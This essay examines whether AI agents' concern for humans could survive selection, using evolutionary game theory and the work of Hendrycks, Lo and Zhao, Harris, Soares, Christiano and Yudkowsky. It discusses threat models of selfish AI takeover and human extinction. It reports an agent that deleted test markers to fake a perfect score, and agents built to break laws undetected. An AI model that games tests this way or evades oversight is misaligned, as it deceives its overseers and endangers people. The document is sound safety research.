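# Evolutionary stability of human-preserving dispositions among AI agents

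## What it would mean for concern for humans to be evolutionarily stable

Evolutionary game theory studies how traits spread or vanish in a population when a trait's success may depend on what others do. Biologists developed it to explain sex ratios and fights between animals, and social scientists later applied it to beliefs and norms. Its central idea is evolutionary stability. A trait is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, no rare alternative can spread. Economists have recently applied this idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that make decisions and act on their own. They ask whether a tendency in some agents to give up resources for the sake of humans can last if agents multiply according to the resources they gather.

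*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) considers AI agents that run farms. Some farms grow barley and others grow hops, and a farm has to trade with one of the other kind to get beer. Each agent follows a short written constitution, the simplest of which has two rules: return at least half of the beer to humans, and avoid rotten seeds. The agent invests the rest of its beer in expansion. Farms die at a steady rate, and the agents that invested most take over most of the vacant plots, where the new farms inherit their constitutions. Agents also revise their constitutions. If a revision drops the first rule, that farm invests all its beer, takes over more plots than its neighbours, and passes the shortened constitution on to the new farms.

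In the general case, a population contains preservers, which devote a share c of their reproductive resources to humans, and non-preservers, which devote none. The question is how x, the share of preservers, changes over time. The process doesn't require any agent to dislike humans or want to multiply, but it does require that AI agents be subject to selection. Whether they are is a separate dispute, which includes Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument about competition among AI developers.

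### Sparing, protecting and providing

Concern for humans can mean at least three things, and they do not cost the same.

An agent *spares* humans if it refrains from harming them or taking what they need, even when it would benefit from doing so. What it gives up may be nothing on most days, but it is a lot when humans occupy land or use electricity that the agent could turn into more copies of itself.

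*Protecting* humans means stopping other agents from harming them. The resources this takes depend on how many attackers there are and how strong they are. In a population of only preservers, there is nobody to guard against, so protection takes almost no resources. As non-preservers multiply, protection takes more resources, and there are fewer protectors to provide them.

An agent *provides* for humans if it gives them food, power, medical care or income. Providing takes a continuing share of the agent's output, whether or not anyone threatens the recipients. The beer in Chassang's model is provision, and so is the helpful service in Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), such as public-health work and infrastructure upkeep. Results from both models therefore apply primarily to provision, and apply to sparing and protecting humans only to the extent that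 these also leave the agent with fewer resources.

Biologists who study conservation make a similar distinction. *Value of species and the evolution of conservation ethics* (Hare, Blossey and Reeve, 2018) lists restraint in consumption, changes to the environment and direct provision as ways in which one species can sacrifice something to benefit another. Changes to the environment are at most a loose match for protection, since they need not involve an attacker.

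### The test for stability

An agent's fitness is the expected number of copies or successors it leaves, relative to other agents. Its strategy is the inherited rule behind its behaviour, such as "spend c on humans" or "spend nothing". A mutant is an agent whose strategy differs from the one nearly all other agents have. A copying error, a developer's edit or the agent's own revision could produce one. A mutant invades if its strategy starts out rare and its share of the population grows.

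For software, Lo and Zhao define an individual, or instance, as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year.

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, in a 1973 paper on animal conflict. Maynard Smith gave Price the credit for the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*. Write E(A, B) for the payoff, in fitness, to an agent with strategy A when it meets an agent with strategy B. A resident strategy R is an ESS if, for every possible mutant M, one of two conditions holds:

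1. E(R, R) > E(M, R). A rare mutant meets residents almost all the time, and does worse against them than they do against one another.
2. E(R, R) = E(M, R) and E(R, M) > E(M, M). The mutant does equally well against residents, but residents do better against mutants than mutants do against one another.

The second condition is needed because mutants can take over even if they do no better against residents than residents do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), residents earn 1 from every encounter. A mutant also earns 1 when it meets a resident, so selection does not remove it. But two mutants that meet earn 2 each, so they start to take over once there are a few of them.

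An unconditional preserver gives its share to humans regardless of which other agents it meets. If a non-preserver's fitness is 1, a preserver's is 1 − c, and neither value depends on which type the agent meets. Preservers fail the first condition because 1 − c cannot exceed 1 when c is positive. They also fail the second, which requires a tie, so unconditional preserving is not an ESS. Non-preservers pass the first condition because 1 is greater than 1 − c, so ignoring humans is an ESS.

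If preserving humans did not lower an agent's payoff, every payoff would equal 1, and preservers would still not be evolutionarily stable because the second condition requires a strict advantage. Selection would neither favor nor oppose them, so their share of the population would drift. An agent that only protects, by shielding humans without hurting the attacker, also fails the second condition. Among its own kind it loses no payoff, so a mutant that ignores humans may do no better than tie with it. Once such mutants exist, though, shielding lowers the protector's payoff but not theirs.

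An equivalent test is whether residents have an invasion barrier, a threshold for the mutants' share of the population below which residents always have strictly higher fitness. Unconditional preservers have no such barrier, because even one non-preserver among a million preservers has the full advantage c, and non-preservers keep that advantage however common they become.

### The replicator equation

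The ESS test compares payoffs and leaves out the path by which the population changes. Taylor and Jonker supplied one in 1978 with what biologists call the replicator dynamics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the equation from a rule of simple bookkeeping: a type's share in the next generation equals its present share, multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. For preservers,

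x′ = x · w / W

where x is their share now, x′ their share one generation later, w the fitness of a preserver and W the average fitness of the whole population. Subtract x from both sides, assume that the change per generation is small, and the rule becomes

dx/dt = x · (w − W) / W

The left side is the rate at which the preservers' share changes. The right side includes the factor x because new preservers come only from existing ones. The equation has no mutation, so a type that disappears cannot return. The preservers' share grows when w − W is positive, meaning they do better than average, and shrinks when it is negative. Dividing by W makes the rate depend on relative success, so doubling everyone's output doesn't change it.

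For unconditional preservers w is 1 − c. The average is x(1 − c) + (1 − x), which simplifies to 1 − cx. Putting both into the equation gives

dx/dt = −c · x(1 − x) / (1 − cx)

As long as both types are present and c lies between 0 and 1, everything after the minus sign is positive. The preservers' share therefore falls from every mixed starting point. With c at 0.1, a population that is 99 per cent preservers is 98.9 per cent preservers a generation later. A smaller c slows the fall and does not reverse it. The share stands still only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the rest point at x = 1 lasts until the first non-preserver turns up. (The equation describes very large populations. Small ones with recurring mutations need a further notion, stochastic stability.)

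Chassang reaches the same result with the same form of equation. In his model, a farm's fitness is the share of beer it keeps multiplied by the proportion of its trades that go through. He calls a population stable if it returns to its original composition after a few mutants enter. An all-selfish population is stable in this sense, but a population that shares with humans and trades with everyone is not.

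He also ran the farms as a simulation, with a language model making the decisions, and unconditional sharing declined quickly there too. The commitments seldom vanished in one step, and instead weakened, acquired conditions, or gave way to notes about which seeds yielded best. This is roughly what we would expect from the payoffs, since a mutant that gives half as much as its neighbours already has an advantage. But the simulation is weaker evidence for selection than it looks, because some of the loss may come from the way the constitutions were rewritten. After each round the language model revised every constitution, with instructions to add new observations, and a random quarter of the farms had one principle rewritten from scratch. Such repeated rewriting would gradually remove an old rule even if sharing did not lower a farm's payoff.

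### Why ordinary cooperation is an easier case

The simplest form of cooperation among agents also fails this test. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns more than a cooperator whatever the partner does, so under the replicator equation the population evolves to universal defection. Biologists have found many circumstances in which cooperation survives, but they all depend on cooperators producing a surplus for one another, which preservers do not do.

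The public goods game illustrates the difference. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) sets out its standard form. Each player may put one unit into a common pool. The pool is then multiplied, for example by 3 in a game with five players, and split equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. A gift to humans has the same structure with a multiplier of zero, because none of the pool comes back to the players.

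| Who contributes | Payoff in the public goods game | Payoff when the pool goes to humans |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 each | −1 each |
| Four of the five | 1.4 to each contributor, 2.4 to the one who withholds | −1 to each contributor, 0 to the one who withholds |
| Nobody | 0 each | 0 each |

In the public goods game, a player gains 0.4 by withholding, so contribution dies out in a well-mixed population. But each member of a group of five contributors earns 2, while members of a group of five withholders earn nothing. Contributing can therefore outcompete withholding if contributors mostly meet each other, through kinship, geography or choice of partner. When the pool goes to humans, preservers do no better grouped together than dispersed, because they receive nothing from each other's contributions.

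Kinship among AI agents would not sustain concern for humans, even if the agents were copies of one model. Hamilton's rule, the standard result on helping relatives, holds that selection favours help when relatedness multiplied by the benefit to the relative exceeds the fitness the helper loses. Copies are as closely related as possible, so selection would easily favour cooperation among them. But a gift to humans brings the other copies no benefit, so their relatedness would not lead selection to favour it.

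Competition between groups also selects against preservers. Chassang contrasts his problem with work by Boyd and colleagues (2003) on human societies, where punishing cheats can persist despite disadvantaging the punisher, because it sustains cooperation within the group and so helps the group against its rivals. Transfers to humans instead divert output from expansion, so preservers put their whole group at a disadvantage. With c at 0.1, a group that is 90 per cent preservers has an average fitness of 0.91, against 0.99 for a group that is 10 per cent preservers.

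The underlying difficulty is that the beneficiaries are outside the reproducing population. Biologists face the same difficulty in explaining help between species. Darwin, in *On The Origin of Species*, held that natural selection cannot produce anything in one species for the exclusive good of another. Wyatt, West and Gardner (2013), in *Can natural selection favour altruism between species?*, examined this claim formally with a spatial model of two species. Selection in the model can favour indiscriminate help to the other species, which appears to contradict Darwin. But they showed that the model can always be read as altruism within the helper's own species, and so they side with him. Quickfall and Marshall (2017), in *The evolution of mutualism with modifiers*, reach a similar view by adding genes that switch costly donation off. They argue that where donation survives these genes, the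 real beneficiary is the donor's own species, and the partner species is a means of helping it.

So help to outsiders can evolve if enough of the benefit returns to the helper. According to Hare and colleagues, giving up fitness to help another species is adaptive when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the helper's return per unit of that benefit, exceeds the fitness given up. The recipient need not intend to repay anything, so a farmer who looks after a crop meets this condition.

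Depending on humans may not be enough to make AI agents' concern for them evolutionarily stable. Humans build the data centres, supply the power and restart failed systems, so an agent that keeps them alive appears to benefit itself. But its competitors get the same benefit without helping. The rule considers only whether an agent does better by helping than by doing nothing, whereas selection depends on whether it does better than those competitors.

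Lo and Zhao prove that, in their model, dependence on humans is not enough to sustain helpful behaviour, whereas Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because they depended on them. In a normal generation of the model, a self-directed instance leaves m offspring and a helpful one leaves m(1 − c). If humans reward both kinds with equal probability, which is a targeting accuracy a of one half, both totals rise by the same amount and the gap of mc remains. After a breakdown that hits every instance at once, humans restore both kinds equally often, so helpful instances gain no advantage there either. The growth-optimal share of helpful behaviour is then exactly zero. The result also covers lineages whose instances help only some of the time.

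### Whether it would arise, and whether it would suffice

Lo and Zhao insist on separating three questions that are easily confused: whether helpful behaviour emerges, whether it persists, and whether it is enough for humans to survive. Showing that helpful behaviour is an ESS answers only the second question.

A disposition can emerge without selection. Developers can train it into every agent they release, and Chassang's simulations start this way, with all 100 farms sharing one constitution. A trait's prevalence today is therefore poor evidence of its stability. Conversely, a rule that benefits its followers only when many others follow it could be stable once common but never spread from a few agents.

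Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as the rate without AI plus a term for AI activity. Helpful activity adds to the term and self-directed activity subtracts from it, and the term weighs more as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If a unit of help does as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, AI activity hurts humans on balance whenever less than half of it is helpful. Selection might then hold the helpful share at 30 per cent indefinitely, and humans could still die out once there was enough AI to outweigh their own growth. Lo and Zhao assume this equation and do not estimate it from data, so it shows that a stable level of help can be too low for humans to survive, but gives little indication of how far short it might fall. Whether a disposition is enough also depends on what it leads agents to do and what humans need from them. Agents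 that reliably spared humans but provided nothing might be enough for people who could still feed themselves, but not for people who had come to rely on machines for food.

In the baseline, preservers have a payoff of 1 − c and non-preservers have a payoff of 1, so sustaining preservers requires changing one of these payoffs. Humans might reward the agents that help them. Other agents might take good treatment of humans as a sign of a trustworthy partner, or might refuse to deal with agents that neglect humans. Such a refusal might be effective enough to last if preservers are the majority early on. A very small c alone would only slow the preservers' decline, because non-preservers would still have the higher payoff.

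## Whether AI agents are subject to natural selection

The replicator equation assumes that agents multiply at different rates and pass on their dispositions. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions a population must meet for natural selection to act on it: its members must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents in how well they do. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine*, his 1985 version reduced these to three abstract principles: variation, differential fitness and heredity. Software can meet all three because none of them requires genes.

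### What multiplies, and how fast

At least four things could multiply in a population of AI agents, and an individual and a generation differ from one to the next.

| What multiplies | An individual | A generation | How the disposition passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model families | A running copy of a model | One cycle of training and release | Reused designs, data and training environments |
| Fine-tuned variants | A running copy of an adapted model | One round of further training | The parent's weights, partly changed |
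| Agents with editable instructions | A program or set of instructions that runs on a model | One revision and trial | Text or code, copied with edits |
| Ideas | One agent's version of an idea | One act of passing it on | Messages or imitation |

Model families are the least obvious case of inheritance, because developers often train a new model from scratch. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that model families still qualify. He replaces heredity with "retention", which requires only that later agents resemble earlier ones, and they do because developers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked. Designs can also spread between competing companies. His example is Microsoft replacing Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

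Fine-tuned variants fit the description of natural selection more easily. A developer or user makes one by training a model's weights, the numbers set by earlier training, a little further for some purpose. The variant keeps most of its parent's traits, and people make more copies and descendants of the variants they find useful.

Agents with editable instructions can evolve while the underlying model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is one example. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes how the system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on coding problems. Test performance largely determines which agents produce offspring. A human-preserving agent and one that isn't could therefore run on the same weights and differ by a line in their instructions.

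Ideas can spread without any agent leaving more copies of itself. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion to their paper on coexistence, cites OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, in which roughly 10,000 agents shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. An idea's fitness is the rate at which agents adopt it, which may have little to do with how much it harms them. Hendrycks points out that ideologies have spread among humans while ruining their followers. Concern for humans could therefore spread by persuasion even if it slowed the expansion of the agents that held it. Indifference could spread the same way, including among agents whose developers had trained them to care.

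The speed of selection depends heavily on the length of a generation. In the baseline from the previous section, with c at 0.1, preservers fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent in about 87 generations. That is more than 40 years if a generation is a six-month cycle of training and release, and less than four days if it is an hourly revision of instructions.

### Hendrycks's argument

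AI agents can meet Lewontin's conditions, but this leaves open what selection would favour and whether it would outweigh developers' intentions. Hendrycks's answer to both questions has two premises.

The first is that natural selection produces selfish behaviour except in limited circumstances, and he does not expect those circumstances to hold for AI. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps spread an organism's own information, often at the expense of others. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself and would not last.

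The second premise is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. Developers decide what to build and customers decide what to use, which looks like the opposite of natural selection, but Hendrycks argues that competition leaves them little choice. Companies and countries that hold back lose ground to those that don't, and companies with less capable designs copy the more capable ones. Safety measures may then have little effect on which designs survive. He also expects agents to take over the design of later agents, which would make the original developers' intentions matter even less.

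He illustrates the pressure with two companies. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that would help and go undetected. It will tend to outperform the first even if it seldom does so.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will be selfish and will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. He argues that a careful developer can't prevent this alone, because others will release less altruistic agents that outcompete the careful developer's. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process.

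He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already works this way. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning replaced such programs because it performed better, although people understand it less. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that they prefer agents with less concern for humans. Customers may well want agents that are both opaque and considerate.

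Hendrycks also uses "selfish" both for agents that propagate themselves and for agents that are indifferent to humans. An agent can do the first without being indifferent, because serving humans may be how it propagates. Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated breed can be described as a set of selfish replicators, but they deny that this tells us anything about the animals' character. Poodle genes, for example, have spread because people like poodles. Hendrycks lists both being useful to the user and merely appearing useful among the traits likely to help an AI agent spread. An agent that spends c on humans and gains more than c in extra copies from them is selfish by his definition and a preserver by ours. So his first premise implies indifference only where concern for humans gains an agent too few extra copies to make up for c.

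### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich object mainly to the second premise. They hold that Lewontin's conditions are a bare minimum, and that processes meeting them can be more or less Darwinian. They take this from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully traits are copied and how much success depends on an individual's own features. The dimension that matters most for AI is how far an intelligent agent directs the process. The more such an agent chooses the variations and the criteria of success, the less the process resembles the evolution of animals such as lions.

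They call selection under human control domestication. Even ruthless competition can favour docility if breeders want it. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI agents could endanger human societies if they "go feral", reproducing on their own without human supervision. In a popular essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) argues that the danger of a superintelligent machine depends on whether it evolved by natural selection.

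Software has already evolved without humans selecting it, though only in a contained environment. In a system called Tierra, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved, followed by programs that were parasites on them. Boudry argues that AI products have a different history, because companies, customers and regulators all push for obedient and helpful systems.

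Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry dispute this comparison in a 2026 paper to which Boudry replies. They object that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not affect whether people could control the animals, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence. They add that nobody is in charge of the breeding. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can cheaply copy and alter them, and a platform might select for engagement or the ability to evade filters even if the original developer selected for docility.

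Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed humans without becoming harder to control. He also compares the many users of AI to the many people who bred dogs, whose different tastes made dogs diverse rather than uniformly vicious.

The comparison with dogs is less reassuring about preservers than it appears, because a dog breeder can indulge unusual tastes for life, while a company that prefers an expensive agent may go out of business. If concern for humans lowers a company's output, competition can lead the surviving companies to choose agents without it, as Hendrycks predicts. Docility is also not the same as concern for humans in general, since a company could breed an agent that obeys its owner and neglects everyone else.

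Breeders may also get something other than what they wanted. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect fabricated tool use. This was domestication, because people had set the test, but the agent had not acquired the trait they were trying to breed.

### How AI inheritance differs from biology

A computer can copy a model's weights without error. Cells copy DNA almost without error. Boudry and Friederich cite mutation rates of at most about one in ten billion base pairs per generation. Natural selection requires accurate but imperfect copying, because a population of exact copies has no mutants. Human-preserving agents in such a population would face no invaders, however many resources they devoted to humans.

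Most variation in AI comes from people or agents who alter designs on purpose, so they can choose how much designs vary. They can also redesign an agent from scratch or copy a single feature from a rival. Boudry and Friederich argue that such large changes and borrowing weaken natural selection, which works best on small changes within separate lines of descent.

The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, separates the effect of selection from the effect of redesign. Let z be any trait, such as the share of resources an agent spends on humans, and w and W an agent's fitness and the average fitness, as before. Then

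change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + average change in z from parent to offspring

The first term is the covariance of the trait with fitness. It is negative when agents that preserve humans get nothing back. The second term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. In biology this term mostly reflects blind mutation. Among AI agents it can be large, and it can be positive or negative, depending on what the designer of the successors is trying to achieve.

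Lo and Zhao compare three ways a population might adapt. Each agent in their model chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds in a given generation. An agent inherits a probability of choosing the first action, and a lineage grows fastest when that probability matches how often the action succeeds. In their example, the first action's success rate suddenly rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and one agent in 10,000 already has the new best probability. They count the generations until the growth lost to outdated behaviour falls to 1 per cent of its initial level.

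- Under *Darwinian* evolution, inherited behaviour is fixed, and the population improves only as the rare adapted lineage spreads. This takes about 145 generations.
- Under *Lamarckian* evolution, agents also learn and pass on what they have learned. If they close a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, it takes about 22.
- Under *agent-directed* evolution, agents also try out variants of themselves before learning. With one variant per generation, which closes up to half of the gap, it takes about 6. With ten variants and an evaluator that picks the best, it takes about 4.

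The order could be different. In this example, learning meets Lo and Zhao's condition for beating selection in the long run only if it closes at least about 8 per cent of the gap each generation.

They also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Learning and search carry a lineage to that target, and it arrives sooner when there are more variants. But selection still favours any lineage that has the growth-maximising behaviour, and such a lineage eventually takes over. The takeover is slower the closer the target is to the optimum.

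Lo and Zhao intend this as a warning about faulty evaluation, but it also applies to concern for humans that reduces fitness, since such concern departs from what maximises growth. By analogy, developers could within a few generations train agents to preserve humans, and selection could still remove those agents over many generations, provided that some lineage escaped the training. The model contains no humans, so it can't be used to estimate how long this would take.

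### When agents design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models the case furthest from biology, in which each program designs its own successors and no design ever recurs. The possible programs form an infinite branching tree. Humans can't choose what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its descendants receive, and that amount defines the program's fitness.

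Long-run success then depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of a program, and let Z(s) be the total size of its lineage after s generations. The exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

when that limit exists. It is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies in each generation, and the average is geometric. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 4 and 1 has an exponent of 2, so it eventually loses to one that stays at 2.2, although its ordinary average is 2.5.

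A preserver with low fitness today could therefore win if it designed better successors than its rivals. But its lineage might survive without keeping its concern for humans. Harris counts a trait as heritable only if all successors of a program with the trait also have it, so by his definition this concern isn't heritable if a preserver designs non-preservers.

Fitness need not rise in his model. According to Fisher's fundamental theorem, a standard result in biology, average fitness never falls if there is no mutation, but this is not guaranteed under self-design. If every program has exactly one possible successor, the population moves along a single path, so selection has no alternatives to favour and fitness can decline towards zero.

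Locked copies change this result. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only reproduces itself. Harris proves that if every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a locked copy, and fitness has an upper limit, almost the whole population ends up near the highest fitness that any program can reach. This happens because good designs no longer disappear when their successors are worse. Without an upper limit, large numbers of low-fitness programs can keep reappearing.

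Locking does not by itself protect concern for humans. A locked preserver cannot mutate, but if its fitness is 1 − c, it still loses ground to a locked non-preserver with a fitness of 1. Locking preserves whichever trait earns the most computing power. Really benefiting humans could be that trait if they reward it accurately, though Harris also finds that deception spreads if it too is rewarded. His model leaves out communication and strategic interaction between lineages, so it can't be used to tell whether agents could hold one another to a norm.

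### When the question of stability arises

Asking whether preservers can resist invasion assumes that many agents compete. A million copies of one model with one policy would not count as competitors, because the same disposition spreads whichever copy multiplies. Hendrycks expects agents to vary, because many developers have improved AI gradually, and armies, companies and private users want different things from it.

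Inheritance must also be imperfect, so that non-preservers appear, but successors must still resemble their parents to some degree. If they did not, designers alone would determine the share of preservers in each generation.

Finally, there must be no single authority over copying. Suppose such an authority restores concern for humans in a fraction r of the new agents that lack it in each generation. In the baseline, selection multiplies the non-preservers' share by 1/(1 − cx) each generation, and the authority multiplies it by 1 − r. These effects balance when cx = r, so the preservers' share, x, settles at r/c. With c at 0.1, correcting 5 per cent of the new non-preservers each generation keeps preservers at half the population, and correcting 10 per cent eventually eliminates non-preservers.

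Such an authority could miss most non-preservers and still succeed, but it would have to be able to inspect every lineage. A lineage of non-preservers that it never inspects has a fitness of 1, while the population under its control averages 1 − cx, so the uninspected lineage grows until it dominates. Anyone who can copy and alter published weights without the developer's permission can start such a lineage.

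## How cheap preserving humans would have to be

Where no authority can inspect every lineage, preservers' share of the population shrinks whenever preserving humans takes any of their resources. The examples so far set c at 0.1, but some writers estimate that sparing humans would take less than a billionth of an advanced agent's resources. With c that small, the share might shrink so slowly that it hardly matters.

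### How long a majority lasts

The decline is easiest to follow through the odds, x/(1 − x), which is the number of preservers for each non-preserver. In one generation the preservers' share changes by a factor of (1 − c)/W and the non-preservers' share by 1/W. Dividing the first by the second removes W, so

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 − c)^t

If 99 per cent of a population are preservers, the ratio of preservers to non-preservers is 99 to 1. Preservers fall to half the population, a ratio of 1 to 1, after ln 99 / −ln(1 − c) generations, or about 4.6/c when c is small.

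| Cost c | Generations until half | At one generation every six months | At one an hour | At 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 44 | 22 years | 2 days | 3 minutes |
| 1 per cent | 457 | 229 years | 19 days | 27 minutes |
| One millionth | 4.6 million | 2.3 million years | 520 years | 6 months |
| One billionth | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion years | 520,000 years | 520 years |

The last column follows Hendrycks, who suggests that AI systems might eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and that millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. Selection would probably be slower, because a generation in the calculation has to be long enough for an agent to gather resources and turn them into copies, which editing its code does not accomplish.

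A larger initial majority delays the preservers' decline surprisingly little. If one agent in a million is a non-preserver at the start, preservers take about 13.8/c generations to fall to half the population, only three times as long as if one in a hundred is.

The same formula gives a price limit. For preservers to remain a majority for T generations, starting from 99 per cent, c has to stay below about 4.6/T. If a billion generations pass in a lifetime, the limit is about five billionths. (A lower c also reduces the majority that preservers need if they are to enforce a norm.)

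### When chance outweighs selection

The replicator equation describes populations so large that luck averages out. In smaller ones, two agents with the same disposition may leave very different numbers of copies because one lost power at a bad moment or found a big customer. The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in the late 1960s that most genetic changes that spread through a species are neutral and spread by chance. In the 1970s, Tomoko Ohta, also a geneticist, extended the argument to "nearly neutral" changes, which have a small effect on fitness. As a rough rule, chance outweighs selection when the difference in fitness is well below 1/N, where N is the population size.

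A simple model called the Moran process makes the rule exact. At each step one agent reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces an agent picked at random. If a single non-preserver appears among preservers, the probability that its descendants eventually take over is

c / (1 − (1 − c)^N)

As c approaches zero, the non-preserver's chance approaches 1/N, because every agent is then equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population. In a population of a million, a neutral mutant has a one-in-a-million chance. If c is 1 per cent, the non-preserver's chance is 1 per cent, or 10,000 times the neutral figure. If c is one billionth, its chance is only 0.05 per cent higher than the neutral figure.

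N should count the units that multiply independently, and there may be few of them. Suppose a million instances belong to 20 model families, and each family's developer decides how many instances to run. N is then closer to 20 than to a million, and even a 1 per cent fitness disadvantage from preserving humans is nearly neutral. A non-preserving family would have a 5.5 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 5 per cent for a family with no fitness advantage.

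But preservers are not stable even when the disposition is nearly neutral, because selection does not restore it after a population loses it. Let u be the probability that a preserver's copy lacks the disposition, and v the probability that a non-preserver's copy gains it. If preserving humans does not affect fitness, a population of N preservers produces about Nu non-preservers per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of having its descendants take over. The population therefore loses the disposition at a rate of u per generation, whatever its size, and regains it at a rate of v. When both rates are low, the population spends v/(u + v) of its time with the disposition, which is 1 per cent if loss is 99 times as likely as gain.

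Agents are probably more likely to lose the trait than to gain it. Many possible revisions would weaken or remove a rule about humans, as some did in Chassang's simulation, while few revisions to an indifferent agent would create one. Designers can raise v by adding the rule to new agents, but the trait then depends on the designers.

Any fitness disadvantage c from preserving humans favors non-preservers further. The chance that one preserver takes over a population of non-preservers is (1 − c)^(N−1), or roughly e^(−cN), times the chance that one non-preserver takes over a population of preservers. This factor shrinks as the population size N grows. With c at one billionth, it is 0.999 in a population of a million and about 1 in 22,000 in a population of ten billion.

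When c is very small, careless redesign is a greater threat to preservers than competition. Suppose one copy in 10,000 loses the disposition and none regains it. In a very large population, preservers would fall from 99 per cent to half in about 6,800 generations, even if c were zero. Competition alone, with c at one billionth, would take about 4.6 billion generations to produce the same fall.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

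Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them while taking resources. Living things store energy, so the AI would harvest them if they yielded more energy than the harvest used. If it built a Dyson sphere, a set of collectors surrounding the Sun, Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it. Humans might also build another superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent this.

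In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the argument lacked numbers. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thought sparing them would set the AI back more through delay, since developing industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by more like a month than a year. Another commenter argued that several AI guards could watch each person while using little energy compared with that person's body.

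Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. He compares asking for that much light to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and argues that Arnault has no reason to pay just because he could easily afford it.

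The two sides largely agree on how much of its resources an AI would need to use to preserve humans, but disagree about whether it would want to. Christiano thinks there are many ways a mind could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that people would spend far more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they doubt exist. Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

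Selection is a separate matter, because it concerns what happens to agents that do care about humans. Yudkowsky's figure implies that selection against them would be very weak. With c at 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, preservers that started as 99 per cent of the population would remain a majority for about ten billion generations.

The figure holds only if the gap in the collectors moves with Earth around its orbit. If the collectors could not move out of the way, they would have to leave a ring open along the entire orbit. That ring would let through about 4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light, nearly 100,000 times as much as Earth needs. A 99 per cent majority would then last only about 108,000 generations.

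A gap is also useless if another agent fills it. The same MIRI essay includes a version of this point, that a developer whose AI was content with a little sunlight would regard that AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even if 99 per cent of agents spare Earth, the other 1 per cent may still be able to block its light. The estimates above cover only sparing Earth, not protecting it from non-preservers, which could take far more resources.

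### Before and after agents leave Earth

The share of the Sun's output that humans need is relevant only to agents that can collect most of that output. Agents that depend on Earth's land, factories and power stations would have to give up a far larger share of their resources to preserve humans. MIRI's essay estimates that human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each. This is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but nearly a quarter of the average output of all the world's power stations today. People get that energy from food, so they do not compete with data centres for it directly, but their farms occupy land that could hold solar panels. Leaving people what they need could plausibly take several per cent of Earth-bound agents' resources.

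A few generations with a high c can reduce the preservers' share of the population more than a vast number with a low c. Suppose c is 5 per cent for 100 generations on Earth, and then 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a billion generations in space. Preservers fall from 99 per cent of the population to 37 per cent over the first 100 generations, and then only to 27 per cent over the next billion.

Delay has a different effect, because it sets a lineage back only once. If agents double their resources every year, a preserver that loses a month has 94 per cent of what it would otherwise have had. If they double every week, it has only 5 per cent. Even then, a 99 per cent majority of preservers would fall only to about 83 per cent, as long as non-preservers did not use their lead to destroy the preservers.

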